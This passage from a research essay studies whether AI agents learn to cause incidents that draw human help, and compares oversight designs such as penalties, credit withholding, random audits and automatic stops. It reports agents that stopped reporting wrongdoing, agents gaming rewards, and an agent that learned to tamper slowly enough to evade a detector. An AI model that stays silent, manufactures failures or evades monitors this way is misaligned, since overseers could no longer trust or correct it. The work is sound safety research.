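| Whistleblowing | 68% of engineers | 36–38% | 53% |
| Cyberattack | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% |

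Reporting fell early and stayed low in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. In the whistleblowing scenario, it fell until about step 170, returned to 68% by step 190 and then slipped again. The overall change in that scenario was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

The agents still refused to do harm themselves. None of them took control from the committee or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every stage. They usually recognised that they could report the problem, too. In the cyberattack scenario, agents considered alerting the evaluation team in at least 97% of runs up to step 180. By step 200 this had fallen to 70%, and none of them sent an alert. (The agents applying the pressure ran on a different version of the model in the last three tests, but reporting was already close to zero by then.)

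Zarov and colleagues suggest that agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it, which left the agents focused on their own organisation, but they have not tested this explanation. It fits the earlier model fairly well, since reporting takes time and adds nothing to the return, so an agent working to a deadline does slightly better by not reporting. But the lack of reward doesn't explain why whistleblowing recovered. The decline also may not be specific to groups. In earlier work that Zarov and colleagues cite, single agents reported wrongdoing less often when tasks were more complex or offered alternatives to reporting.

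If people rely on agents to report problems, silence has the same effect as concealment, even if the agents aren't trying to avoid a response. Zarov and colleagues plan to reward external reports, which would test their explanation but could also create an incentive to manufacture incidents. An agent that earned 1 for each report and lost only 0.2 by causing a small problem would gain by causing problems and reporting them.

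### The oversight game

An agent can also learn to ask for help openly. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an existing AI system with an added control layer, which they treat as the agent. At each step, the system proposes an action and the layer chooses either to "play" (let the action go ahead) or to "ask". At the same time, a human chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
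|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | Proposed action goes ahead | Human can replace the action or shut the system down |

In the driving experiments, a bad action was enough to bring in the instructor. Here the agent gets help only if it asks, so it cannot get a takeover just by failing.

Overman and Bayati's main guarantee applies when the agent starts to play in a situation where it used to ask. Under two conditions, if this change benefits the agent, it can't make the human worse off.

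The first is that the game is a Markov potential game. In such a game, there is a shared quantity called the potential. If one player changes policy while the other doesn't, that player's value changes by exactly as much as the potential. Each player's value can then be split into two parts:

- Agent's value = potential + a term that depends only on the human's policy
- Human's value = potential + a term that depends only on the agent's policy

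The second condition, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that the human's separate term does not fall when the agent plays instead of asking, so the human gets no extra benefit from being asked.

To see why both conditions are needed, suppose the agent gains 2 by playing instead of asking. The human's policy hasn't changed, so the agent's separate term hasn't either, and the potential must have risen by 2. The human therefore gains 2 plus any change in the human's own separate term, which can't be negative under the ask-burden assumption. Without that assumption, the human could lose. If the human had been learning something worth 3 from the agent's questions, the human's separate term would fall by 3, leaving the human 1 worse off.

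The theorem's guarantee does not work in reverse, so it does not rule out an agent that asks for too much attention. Suppose the agent gains 2 by asking more often, but the interruptions reduce the human's separate term by 3. Both conditions still hold, yet the human is 1 worse off.

If both players receive the same reward, any change that benefits the agent benefits the human equally. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward in their main experiments, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If each player also has private rewards or penalties of up to κ per step, the human can still lose at most 4κ / (1 − γ) from such a change, where γ is the discount factor. This limit can be very loose. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, it is 40, not far below the penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in their grid-world experiment.

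### Training a language model to ask

Overman and Bayati also trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one to act as the agent and the other as the human. They used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email or a smart lock. Some steps were safe, and others were risky because the user had left out important information. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but doesn't say how much to trade or whether to buy or sell.

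After training, the agent asked for help at an average of 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones over ten runs. The simulated human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. Results for safe steps varied between runs, and in the worst run the agent asked for help at 19.3% of them.

A language model can learn to call for oversight when doing so improves the return, and mostly stop when it doesn't. But the experiment could not show whether the agent would provoke oversight, because the researchers decided in advance which steps were risky and the agent could only play or ask. The simulated human also never got tired or annoyed, so a real person might respond differently to the same requests.

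### Could current agents learn to provoke a response?

An agent could learn to manufacture incidents only if causing one benefits the agent, as described earlier, and training reinforces the behavior. Several settings meet some of the conditions for this, but none clearly meets them all.

| Setting | Response counts towards reward? | Response comes during the task? | Incidents affect later training? |
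|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight game experiments | Yes, from a simulated human | Yes | Not studied |
| Avalon-M1 training | No reward for reporting | No | Not studied |
| Anthropic's internal tests | Not reported | Yes, but it can end the task | Yes |
| Kiro's on-call agent | No | Yes | No, but corrections are stored as text |

The reward often depends on human judgement, but people don't usually give that judgement in response to failure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. If people rate a fixed set of answers, the agent does not get more of their attention by making a mistake.

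Agents that carry out long tasks often earn reward only for the final result, so a human's repair partway through would count towards the agent's reward. Paying people to monitor large numbers of training runs would be expensive, but another AI could make the repairs instead. The survey of reward hacking describes using advanced language models as critics during training. If a critic corrected the agent's work only after visible mistakes, and the corrected work earned the reward, the agent could learn to make such mistakes even with no human involved.

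Some responses to AI agents now come within seconds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks would lose reward if its task were ended, so it would have more reason to avoid detection than to trigger the classifier. The exception is a task going so badly that ending it early raises the agent's return, as with the stuck robot in the earlier section.

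The response also has to be useful. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample included only failed runs, it may have left out runs in which a response helped. Claude labelled most of the original errors as wrong decisions or invented facts, but none of the categories covered errors made to get a response, so the study could not have identified a manufactured incident.

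Incidents do influence later training. Fortune reported that after the false police tip, Anthropic said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. According to Rijo, the company has also extended its review to the training environments where Claude has internet access. But these changes are meant to discourage the behaviour. Like changes that follow an incident report, they also come too long after the run to give the agent much incentive to manufacture incidents.

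The choice of training data is a more plausible route. Suppose a company saves sessions in which an agent makes a mistake, an engineer rescues it and the task ends well, then trains its next model to imitate the whole session. The model learns to copy the mistake as well as the recovery. Training only on the engineer's actions would avoid this. This case is hypothetical, but a company might not notice the problem, because the copied mistakes would look like ordinary ones.

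## How can a manufactured incident be recognised?

A manufactured incident can look exactly like an ordinary mistake, so a log of the agent's actions is rarely enough to identify one. A better test is to change how people respond to incidents and see whether the agent causes more or fewer of them. Clinical psychologists have tested human behaviour this way for decades. Developers could run a similar experiment on AI agents, although nobody seems to have done so yet.

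### Why one incident is not enough

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world AI misbehaviour, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files without being asked. The agent may be pursuing a goal that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten the instructions. The study's AI classifier labels ambiguous cases as ordinary errors. This avoids false accusations, but it would also miss most manufactured incidents, because they can be real errors that training happened to reward.

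*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers reported striking combinations of signs, such as "water bird" for a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Nim may also have signed more or less at random until he got food or tickles. Anecdotes could not rule out these explanations, so the paper recommends that AI researchers use control conditions and state the dull explanation in advance. For a suspected manufactured incident, the dull explanation is that the agent would have failed just as often if nobody had responded to its failures.

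The agent's written reasoning is not conclusive either. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which a hint often changed a model's answer, but the model mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of cases. An agent could likewise learn from people's responses without mentioning them.

### Functional analysis

Functional analysis is a method for finding out what keeps a harmful behaviour going. A clinician observes the same person in several kinds of short session, typically including these:

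- In attention sessions, the clinician ignores the person but responds with concern whenever the behaviour occurs.
- In escape sessions, the clinician sets tasks and allows a break whenever the behaviour occurs.
- In alone sessions, nobody is there to respond.
- In play sessions, the person has toys and company and no tasks, which provides a comparison.

If the behaviour is much more common in attention sessions than in the others, attention is probably maintaining it.

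Iwata and colleagues' *The functions of self-injurious behavior* (1994) summarises 152 such analyses of people with developmental disabilities who hurt themselves. Over 11 years, clinicians had referred them for assessment or treatment.

| What maintained the self-injury | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from tasks or other unpleasant situations | 58 | 38.1% |
| Attention, food or materials | 40 | 26.3% |
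| The sensation itself | 39 | 25.7% |
| More than one of these | 8 | 5.3% |
| No interpretable pattern | 7 | 4.6% |

Self-injury presumably brought most of these people some attention, but attention was the main cause in at most about a quarter of cases. So a behaviour that reliably brings a response does not necessarily happen because of it. Escape was a more common cause, and it has a parallel in AI agents. The stuck robot in the earlier example would gain from any incident that ended its episode, even if nobody helped it with the task.

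The method needs a lot of repetition. Iwata and colleagues ran an average of 26 sessions per person, which took six and a half hours in total. The method also works poorly when the behaviour is rare. In *Preliminary Data on Behavioral Profiles of Youth with Neurodevelopmental Disorders and Trauma*, six of 21 analyses were inconclusive, often because the young people hardly showed the behaviour during the tests. Serious AI incidents could easily be even rarer.

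Observation alone is easier but tells us less. *Direct Observation of the Behaviour of Females with Rett Syndrome* measured how likely self-injury was just before and just after an adult gave attention. Four of seven analyses suggested a relationship, and the other three showed no interpretable pattern. Even a clear relationship would be ambiguous, because adults tend to come over when someone gets hurt, whatever caused the injury. Logs of AI incidents and the responses to them have the same weakness.

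### Attention on a fixed schedule

If attention maintains a behaviour, a clinician can give attention at set times, such as every five minutes, whatever the person does. Clinicians call this noncontingent reinforcement, and Vollmer and colleagues used it to treat self-injury in 1993. According to *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, the timing can also vary, which makes the method more like a random audit.

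*Understanding Self-Restraint in Neurodevelopmental Conditions* describes an experiment that switched between rules for giving attention. Self-injury increased when it brought attention and fell almost to zero when attention came regardless of behaviour. Giving attention for self-restraint, in which people hold or bind their own limbs, increased both self-restraint and self-injury. Rewarding one behaviour can therefore increase another, so a test of AI agents should count every kind of incident, including those that bring no response.

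Richman, Barnard-Brak and colleagues (2015), in *Meta‐analysis of noncontingent reinforcement effects on problem behavior*, combined 55 studies with 91 participants. Problem behaviour fell by about 1.6 standard deviations, a very large effect, and most of the benefit remained when clinicians gave the rewards less often. Rewards that had not been maintaining the behaviour worked almost as well as those that had, so a fall under this treatment is weak evidence that attention was the original cause. *Applying Standards of Effectiveness to Noncontingent Reinforcement* raises the concern that much of the supporting research was done under tightly controlled conditions.

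Clinicians usually combine the treatment with extinction, which means they stop giving the response that maintained the behaviour. The behaviour sometimes becomes more frequent before it declines. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995) found this increase in 24% of 113 data sets. The rate was 36% when clinicians used extinction alone and 12% when they combined it with other procedures. Muething, Cariveau and colleagues (2024), in *Descriptive characteristics of extinction bursts*, also found the increase in 24% of 108 patients. So an increase in incidents just after people stop responding does not rule out the response as their cause.

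### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Unlike a person in a functional analysis, who keeps learning during the sessions, a deployed language model usually has fixed weights, so it may keep causing incidents after people stop responding. It could still adapt within a session, for example by trying something more drastic when a small failure gets no response. But simple Q-learning has no obvious counterpart to the temporary rise, because the estimated value of causing an incident falls as the rewards fall.

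Free attention may also work differently, because a person who has had plenty of company may want less of it, while an agent whose return rises with every response has no such limit. But as in the earlier model, random responses give the agent no reason to cause incidents.

Another difference is that a model may recognise the test. Summerfield and colleagues cite research in which models were good at telling evaluations from real conversations. An agent might behave well in a sandbox but differently in use, so the tasks need to look realistic.

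However, developers can train many copies of the same model and vary only the response to incidents, which is a big advantage over clinicians, who cannot raise the same person twice under different conditions.

### A test for AI agents

Suppose an agent has to fix 20 bugs in a copy of a website, and a crash fires the trigger. A test could work like this:

1. Researchers train three groups of agents from the same starting model, with the same tasks and instructions.
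2. Whenever the site crashes, an automatic safe stop restores it to its state just before the crash. This happens in every group.
3. In the first group, an engineer then fixes one of the remaining bugs, and the repair counts towards the agent's reward. In the second group, nobody helps. In the third, the engineer fixes just as many bugs, but at random times.
4. After training, the researchers freeze the weights and give all the agents new tasks without help. They compare the share of episodes with at least one crash.

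The first two groups provide the basic comparison, because they differ only in whether a person responds to the trigger. But if the first group crashes the site more often than the second, its agents may just have had less practice at fixing bugs, which is also a problem for the driving ablations. The third group gets as much help as the first, so if the first group also crashes the site more often than the third, the timing of the help probably matters. The Tetris experiment used its yoked group in a similar way, and clinicians also use noncontingent reinforcement as an experimental control.

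The third group is an imperfect control because help after a crash may arrive when the agent is struggling, while random help often arrives when it is doing fine. To check this, the researchers could vary how much the help is worth to the agent. With the numbers from the earlier model, an agent gains from causing a crash only if the help is worth more than about 1.14 times what it loses in the crash. Agents that manufacture crashes should start doing so around that value, while agents that are merely clumsy should show no such change.

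The safe stop has to be automatic because a person who stepped in to prevent damage would already be responding to the agent. It must also help or harm the agent equally in all three groups.

Since the experiment may teach some agents to cause crashes, the researchers need a sandbox that is properly isolated from real systems. A configuration mistake connected Anthropic's cybersecurity tests to the internet. Functional analysis carries a similar risk, and *The safety of functional analyses of self-injurious behavior* (2015) acknowledges the criticism that it may expose people to unnecessary injury.

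### How many episodes would it take?

Suppose that crashes occur in 2% of episodes without the response and 4% with it. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

independent episodes. The first bracket reflects the significance level and the 80% chance of detection (the "power"), the second measures the random variation in the two rates, and the last is the difference between them. A bigger effect is much easier to detect. For a rise from 2% to 10%, about 135 episodes per group would do, but a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800.

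However, 1,140 episodes from a single training run are not independent, because they all come from one agent with one history. If that agent happened to crash the site early in training and got useful help, it may have learned to crash it again, which would affect all its later episodes. An agent trained in another run with the same settings might never learn this. Testing the first agent ten thousand times would measure its crash rate very precisely, but would provide little evidence of how the response affects agents in general.

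Differences between runs can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared three runs of the same fine-tuning recipe that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points, more than any change to the data or recipe produced. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents trained other language models. The standard deviation of test scores across three seeds was usually one to three points, but reached 6.9 in one case. Neither study measured incidents, so the variation in crash rates could be larger or smaller.

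The researchers should therefore treat each run's crash rate as one observation. If these rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points within each group, detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 17 runs per group, even with unlimited episodes from each run. If the standard deviation is 1 point, six runs per group are enough. A pilot study could estimate the standard deviation before the full experiment.

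They should also publish the rate for every run. If three runs out of ten reach 10% and the rest stay at 2%, three agents learned to crash the site often and the other seven didn't, but the 4.4% average looks like a small effect on every agent.

### Clues in the logs of a deployed agent

Developers often can't run this experiment on an agent already in use, but its logs may contain clues. If the agent can tell when reviewers are available, manufactured incidents should cluster at those times. *Stimulus-control and resistance to extinction in attention-maintained SIB* (Hanley et al., 1997) reports a similar pattern in a young man whose self-injury was sensitive to attention. It continued at a low rate during tasks and play, when someone was with him, and gradually declined in sessions where he was alone.

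Such a cluster can also have innocent causes. Reviewers mostly work during the day, when agents may get harder tasks, and reviewers may notice incidents that nobody would record at night. Developers could account for both by assigning reviewers to shifts at random and counting incidents automatically.

Manufactured incidents may also fall just over the trigger's threshold. Suppose software scores each session for apparent danger and calls in a reviewer at 70. If more serious incidents are worse for the agent, it has reason to aim for 71 rather than 95. But genuine incidents may also score just over 70, because minor failures are usually more common than serious ones and the reviewer may step in before the score rises further.

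Comparing the number of scores just below and just above the threshold is more informative. Suppose the threshold is 70. If 110 sessions score 65–69, we might expect about 100 to score 70–74. Counts of 60 and 150 would be suspicious, while an excess just below 70 would suggest concealment. An excess above 70 may still have a harmless cause, for instance if every network timeout scores 72. To check, the developers could move the threshold to 80 and continue training. The scores of manufactured incidents should gradually move with it, whereas timeouts would still score 72.

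A third clue is that incidents become less frequent after people stop responding to them, provided that the agent is still learning. But the rate may also fall because the agent is getting better at its job. And if the developers stopped responding after an unusually bad month, the next month would probably have been better anyway, as with the factory injuries discussed earlier. Bringing the response back helps to separate these explanations, because manufactured incidents should then increase again, while a more skilful agent should keep its skill.

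Some patterns suggest that incidents were not manufactured. If incidents were just as common early in training, before the agent had ever received help, the help is unlikely to have caused them. Manufacture is also less likely if incidents are equally common in parts of the system that no trigger covers, since they bring no response there. But an agent that learned to cause failures where they brought help might also cause them in similar places where they don't, so the second pattern is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

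## Which changes to oversight remove the incentive, and what do they cost?

The most promising change is to separate the emergency response from the human attention that feeds training. An automatic stop handles the emergency, and people review randomly chosen episodes whether or not the stop fired. Nobody seems to have tested this combination against manufactured incidents, so the case for it is mostly theoretical. Simpler remedies have more evidence but also serious drawbacks. Penalties can teach an agent to hide incidents or do nothing, withholding credit wastes data, and random audits on their own leave emergencies unattended.

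In the earlier model, an agent gains by causing an incident when (qI − qN)(A − p) > c, where c is the agent's loss from the incident itself. Each remedy changes the chances of attention (qI and qN), its value to the agent (A) or the penalty that comes with it (p).

### Penalising takeovers

A penalty raises p, as EGPO's cap and HACO's intervention cost did. How well this works varies a lot between tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) counted how often a safeguard corrected a learner's actions. In one simulated task, a small penalty cut the average from 170 corrections to about 1, but a penalty ten times as large reduced it only to 51. In another task, the average fell from 200 to 162 with one penalty and to 98 with another.

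Designers also have to decide which steps to penalise. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people intervened mostly after a robot had stalled, and the action it had chosen at that point was about as good as those it chose when nobody intervened. Penalising only the last step before an intervention would therefore often punish a reasonable action.

*Res-HIL* penalises the last step before a takeover most and earlier steps less. It stops penalising takeovers after a set number per episode so that the penalties don't outweigh the task reward. In the model, p then drops to zero, so further takeovers carry no penalty. *Res-HIL* also penalises failed episodes, which increases the robot's gain from being rescued.

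A penalty doesn't specify what the agent should do instead. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe a simulated lander whose supervisor stepped in if it descended too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid interventions stayed in the air and never landed. Pronovost and colleagues show that this objective identifies the right policy only if the interventions are very informative, for instance if the supervisor corrects every departure from the best action. If the supervisor prevents only crashes, many useless policies avoid interventions equally well.

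The remedy also penalises the learner for moving away from a prior policy, such as one copied from demonstrations, and with this penalty the lander landed. The method needs a prior policy that already contains some information about the task, but an ordinary task reward can also give an agent an incentive to keep working.

Concealment is harder to prevent. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D world. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's score, so the agent could raise its score by moving the blocks. An ordinary learner tampered this way in 78% of episodes.

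The researchers then trained a detector to recognise tampering. It deducted points for suspected tampering and ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The detector worked on an ordinary agent that it had not seen before, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, this agent tampered and the detector did not stop it. The figure is an average over only two training runs, and the agent was rewarded with points rather than attention. Still, the result shows that penalising alarms can teach an agent to conceal the behaviour that triggers them when that behaviour is still rewarded.

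### Advantage-based intervention

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, combine a penalty with an end to the learner's credit. Their method works as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. A rule estimates how much riskier this action is than following a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. This difference is the "advantage".
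3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over.
4. The learner's training record ends at the rejected action, with a fixed penalty. Nothing that the backup policy does afterwards appears in the record.

The method therefore raises p and removes the benefit of the backup's good driving from A. If the reward for ordinary steps is never negative, a takeover can only reduce the learner's total reward, because the learner loses what it would have earned afterwards.

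Wagener and colleagues prove two things about a learner that has nearly solved this training problem and then runs without the backup. Its safety is close to that of the backup policy, with some extra risk that depends on the threshold and on errors in the risk estimates. Its return also falls short of any comparison policy's by at most

2P / (1 − γ), plus a small training error,

where γ is the discount factor and P is the discounted probability that the comparison policy would trigger the rule. Suppose each step earns at most 1 and γ is 0.99, so that the highest possible return is 100. If the best policy would trigger the rule with probability 1%, the learner loses at most 2 points plus the training error.

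The guarantee holds only if the rule leaves at least one acceptable action in every situation. Otherwise the learner may accept a later penalty in exchange for an earlier reward. Suppose it can earn 1 point now by entering a corridor where, 100 steps later, every action triggers the rule. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 2 points at that stage is discounted to 0.73, so the learner still gains by entering. This is just as dangerous as a manufactured incident, though it isn't one, because the learner isn't seeking the backup's help.

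Wagener and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots. One earned reward for circling at speed but had to stay in a strip narrower than the circle, and the other had to run without letting part of its body get too high or too low. The robots had far fewer unsafe episodes in training than with three established methods, and the final policies performed well. One simple rule for the running robot prevented every violation in training but left the robot unsafe without it, probably because the rule sometimes rejected every available action. Larger penalties made the final policy safer but lowered its return.

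These experiments did not include a learner that kept credit for the backup's actions, so they did not test whether such a learner would manufacture incidents. The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative. The stuck robot from earlier would avoid losing 5 points if a takeover ended its record, so it would still gain 4 after a penalty of 1.

### Withholding credit

Developers can also reduce A directly by not counting what happens because of a takeover. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists four ways to record a step on which a safeguard replaced the agent's action. The record can contain the agent's action, the agent's action with a penalty, the safe action, or both the penalized action and the safe action. Recording only the agent's action creates the mismatch that could teach even a Q-learning driver to provoke takeovers.

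Correct records alone don't remove the incentive if the person later hands back control. Suppose a robot drops a part, a person puts it back in the gripper, and the robot finishes the task and receives a reward of 20. Even if the person's steps receive no reward, value estimates can credit the drop with the robot's 20. Developers therefore have to cut the record at the takeover, so that later rewards don't count towards earlier actions.

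In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this with robots that run on large pretrained models. They divide each episode wherever control changes hands, and label only the robot's steps after the last takeover as "success" or "failure". The robot's earlier steps get no label, and the human's steps serve as examples to imitate.

On three two-armed tasks, such as putting a marker in a pouch and zipping it up, success rates rose from 36% to 92%, from 44% to 88% and from 12% to 38%. Fang and colleagues also changed other parts of training and never tested the credit rule by itself, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed. The rule also needs accurate records of who was in control.

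*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that ordinary training gives too much credit to mistakes before a rescue. In successful episodes where a person had helped, on five real-robot tasks, an ordinary method's value estimates for the poor stretch before the takeover were 0.02 to 0.11 higher than the return that followed.

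The correction uses a model of task progress to find where the robot began to go wrong. If the estimated value of the robot's action at the takeover is higher than that of the human's, the method subtracts the difference from the preceding steps, with the largest reductions closest to the takeover. With this correction, the estimated values fell to between 0.04 and 0.15 below the actual return. These lower estimates may be more accurate, because the actual return included a rescue that the robot could not have performed alone.

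With the full method, average success rose from 58% to 82.5%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47% to 32%. When Liu and colleagues removed only the credit correction on one task, success after 30 minutes was 60% instead of 90%. Human control could have fallen because the robot stopped provoking takeovers or because it made fewer mistakes.

The downside of withholding credit depends on how the human's corrections are used. Discarding them is a bad idea because robots rarely recover from near-failures by themselves. In *ROVE* (2026), where a robot had to wipe writing off a board, a value estimate trained without human examples rated a half-wiped board too highly. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps successful human actions as a reference and ranks up to ten of the robot's preceding steps below it. Its robots reached 90% success on five tasks within 18 to 63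 minutes of training.

Both methods still discard some useful information. If a robot does most of a task well and needs help near the end, Fang's rule gives it no credit for the good part. Luo's ranking can also mark down sensible steps that happened to come just before a takeover.

Language-model agents have the same difficulty. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses training in which the score for the final answer applies to every tool call in a run. A call that recovers from an error loses credit if the final answer is wrong. By the same logic, a mistake would gain credit if an engineer's rescue led to the right answer. The choice of algorithm probably won't prevent this, since *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classifies policy-gradient methods as not safely interruptible without modification.

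### Random audits

Random audits make qI and qN equal, so attention no longer depends on behaviour, much as with a fixed schedule in clinical treatment. But the agent can still gain more from an audit after a failure. Suppose reviewers repair whatever is broken, so an audit adds 5 to the agent's reward after an incident and nothing otherwise. If causing an incident lowers its reward by 1, the net gain at an audit rate of r is 5r − 1. This is negative below 20%, but it reaches 4 if people review everything. Reviewers should therefore rate the work rather than repair it, or at least keep repairs out of the agent's reward.

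Experiments with decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed as a remedy for tampering, give some support for breaking this link. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. An action that corrupts the ratings therefore gets no credit for doing so, as long as it shifts every rating by the same amount.

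In the apple-collecting task, agents trained this way tampered in 6% or 12% of episodes, depending on the algorithm. When the supervisor instead rated the action the agent carried out, the rates were 18% and 26%. The ordinary learner tampered in 78% of episodes, so much of the improvement came from using immediate approval rather than long-term reward.

A manufactured incident that made reviewers more generous should fail for the same reason, since it would raise the rating of any action the agent asked about. But nobody tested this, and a program supplied the ratings, whereas a human would have to judge the long-term consequences of actions the agent never took.

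The main drawback of random audits is that they provide no emergency response. If people audit 3% of episodes after they end, they learn of failures in the other 97% only from their visible effects.

### A split design

An automatic stop can supply that response without giving the agent any help. A split design could work like this:

1. When a sensor detects danger, software halts the agent and puts the system in a safe state. It doesn't continue the task.
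2. Training treats the agent's episode as finished.
3. After the episode, a random draw decides whether a person will review it. The odds are the same for stopped and completed episodes.
4. The reviewer's rating becomes training feedback. Engineers can repair any damage, but their work does not count towards the agent's reward or make its next episode easier.

The review no longer gives the agent a reason to cause incidents, but the stop still might. Let S be the stop's total effect on the agent's return. With the firing rates from the earlier model, causing an incident that lowers the agent's return by 1 is worthwhile only if 0.88 × S > 1, so S must stay below about 1.14 to remove the incentive. If S is negative, the agent has a reason to hide incidents.

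The safe range for S is as wide as the earlier penalty range, but it should be easier to set S within it. A penalty has to match the changing value of a person's help, whereas the value of a bare stop depends mostly on how programmers count the rest of the episode. If they count it as zero, stopping punishes an agent that was doing well and rewards one that was losing points. Armstrong's compensatory reward would avoid both problems if the estimate of the agent's expected return were accurate.

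Parts of this design already exist. In *Parenting* (2019), a supervisor judges clips of an agent's behaviour in small grid worlds, and the agent loses no reward if an episode ends early. *UniIntervene* (2026) automates the emergency response for robots, leaving people only the cases its software can't resolve. But the software also performs a recovery that helps the robot with its task, and failure still triggers the remaining human help.

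A split design would not suit every system. Halting a car on a motorway or a database update partway through may be worse than letting it continue. The stop also misses failures that its sensor doesn't detect. And engineers will want to read the stopped episodes first, which could make failures trigger review again.

### Counting 10,000 episodes

A count with invented numbers makes the costs easier to compare. It assumes that:

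- 100 of 10,000 episodes contain a serious incident, none of them manufactured.
- The trigger fires in 90 of those 100 episodes and in 2% of the other 9,900, or 288 times in all. The same signal operates the automatic stop.
- People respond to every trigger in time under triggered oversight, and watch every episode live under continuous review.
- Under random audits and the split design, people review 288 randomly chosen episodes after they end.
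- Each review takes 15 minutes, and reviewers always recognise an incident.
- Repair time is left out.

| Scheme | Incidents handled at once | Found later | Missed | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 90 | 0 | 10 | 72 |
| Random | 0 | 3 | 97 | 72 |
| Continuous | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Split | 90 | Fewer than 1 | About 10 | 72 |

The split design catches as many incidents as triggered oversight for the same human time, but it also stops 198 good episodes that a person answering the false alarm could have let continue. The result for continuous review holds only if reviewers notice every incident. If tired reviewers noticed only 80%, they would miss 20, twice as many as under triggered oversight.

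Now suppose that agents under triggered oversight learn to manufacture incidents, and do so in 5% of the episodes that would otherwise have been fine. The trigger then fires about 724 times, and answering every alarm takes 181 hours. If reviewers still have only 72 hours and can't tell the alarms apart, they handle 36 of the original 100 incidents. Under the split design, agents would have no reason to cause the extra incidents as long as S stayed in the safe range.

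Under the split design, reviewers see only about three incidents, which gives training very little feedback on failures. They could review stopped episodes more often than others, but this would restore part of the incentive. If a review adds 5 to the agent's return, an incident subtracts 1 and the stop itself has no effect, people can review up to about 24% of stopped episodes and 2% of the rest before the agent gains by causing incidents. They would then read about 22 incidents in 66 hours. Engineers could safely read every stopped episode if what they learned never reached the agent's training.

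In the final table, "measured" means a study observed the effect, though sometimes in a different setting. "Derived" means the effect follows from the models and assumptions above, and "conjectured" means it is a reasonable guess.

| | Triggered | Random | Continuous | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to manufacture | Present if help is worth more than it costs (derived) | None if a review is worth the same after any behaviour (derived) | None if the response is always the same, strong if people repair only failures (derived) | None if the stop barely changes the return (derived) |
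| Incentive to conceal | Present if alarms cost the agent more than they bring (measured, in the apple-collecting task) | Weak when audits are rare (derived) | Strong if reviewers penalise the faults they see (conjectured) | Present if a stop lowers the return (derived) |
| Speed of response | Within the episode (measured, in simulated driving) | After the episode, if at all (derived) | Within the episode while reviewers stay alert (conjectured) | Immediate stop, later review (derived) |
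| Human time per 10,000 episodes | 72 hours, more if agents manufacture incidents (derived) | 72 hours (derived) | 2,500 hours (derived) | 72 hours (derived) |
| Quality of evidence about failures | Many examples, but no estimate of what the trigger misses (derived) | Unbiased (measured, in Danish tax audits), but imprecise for rare failures (derived) | Nearly complete while reviewers stay alert (conjectured) | As for random audits, plus a count of every stop (derived) |
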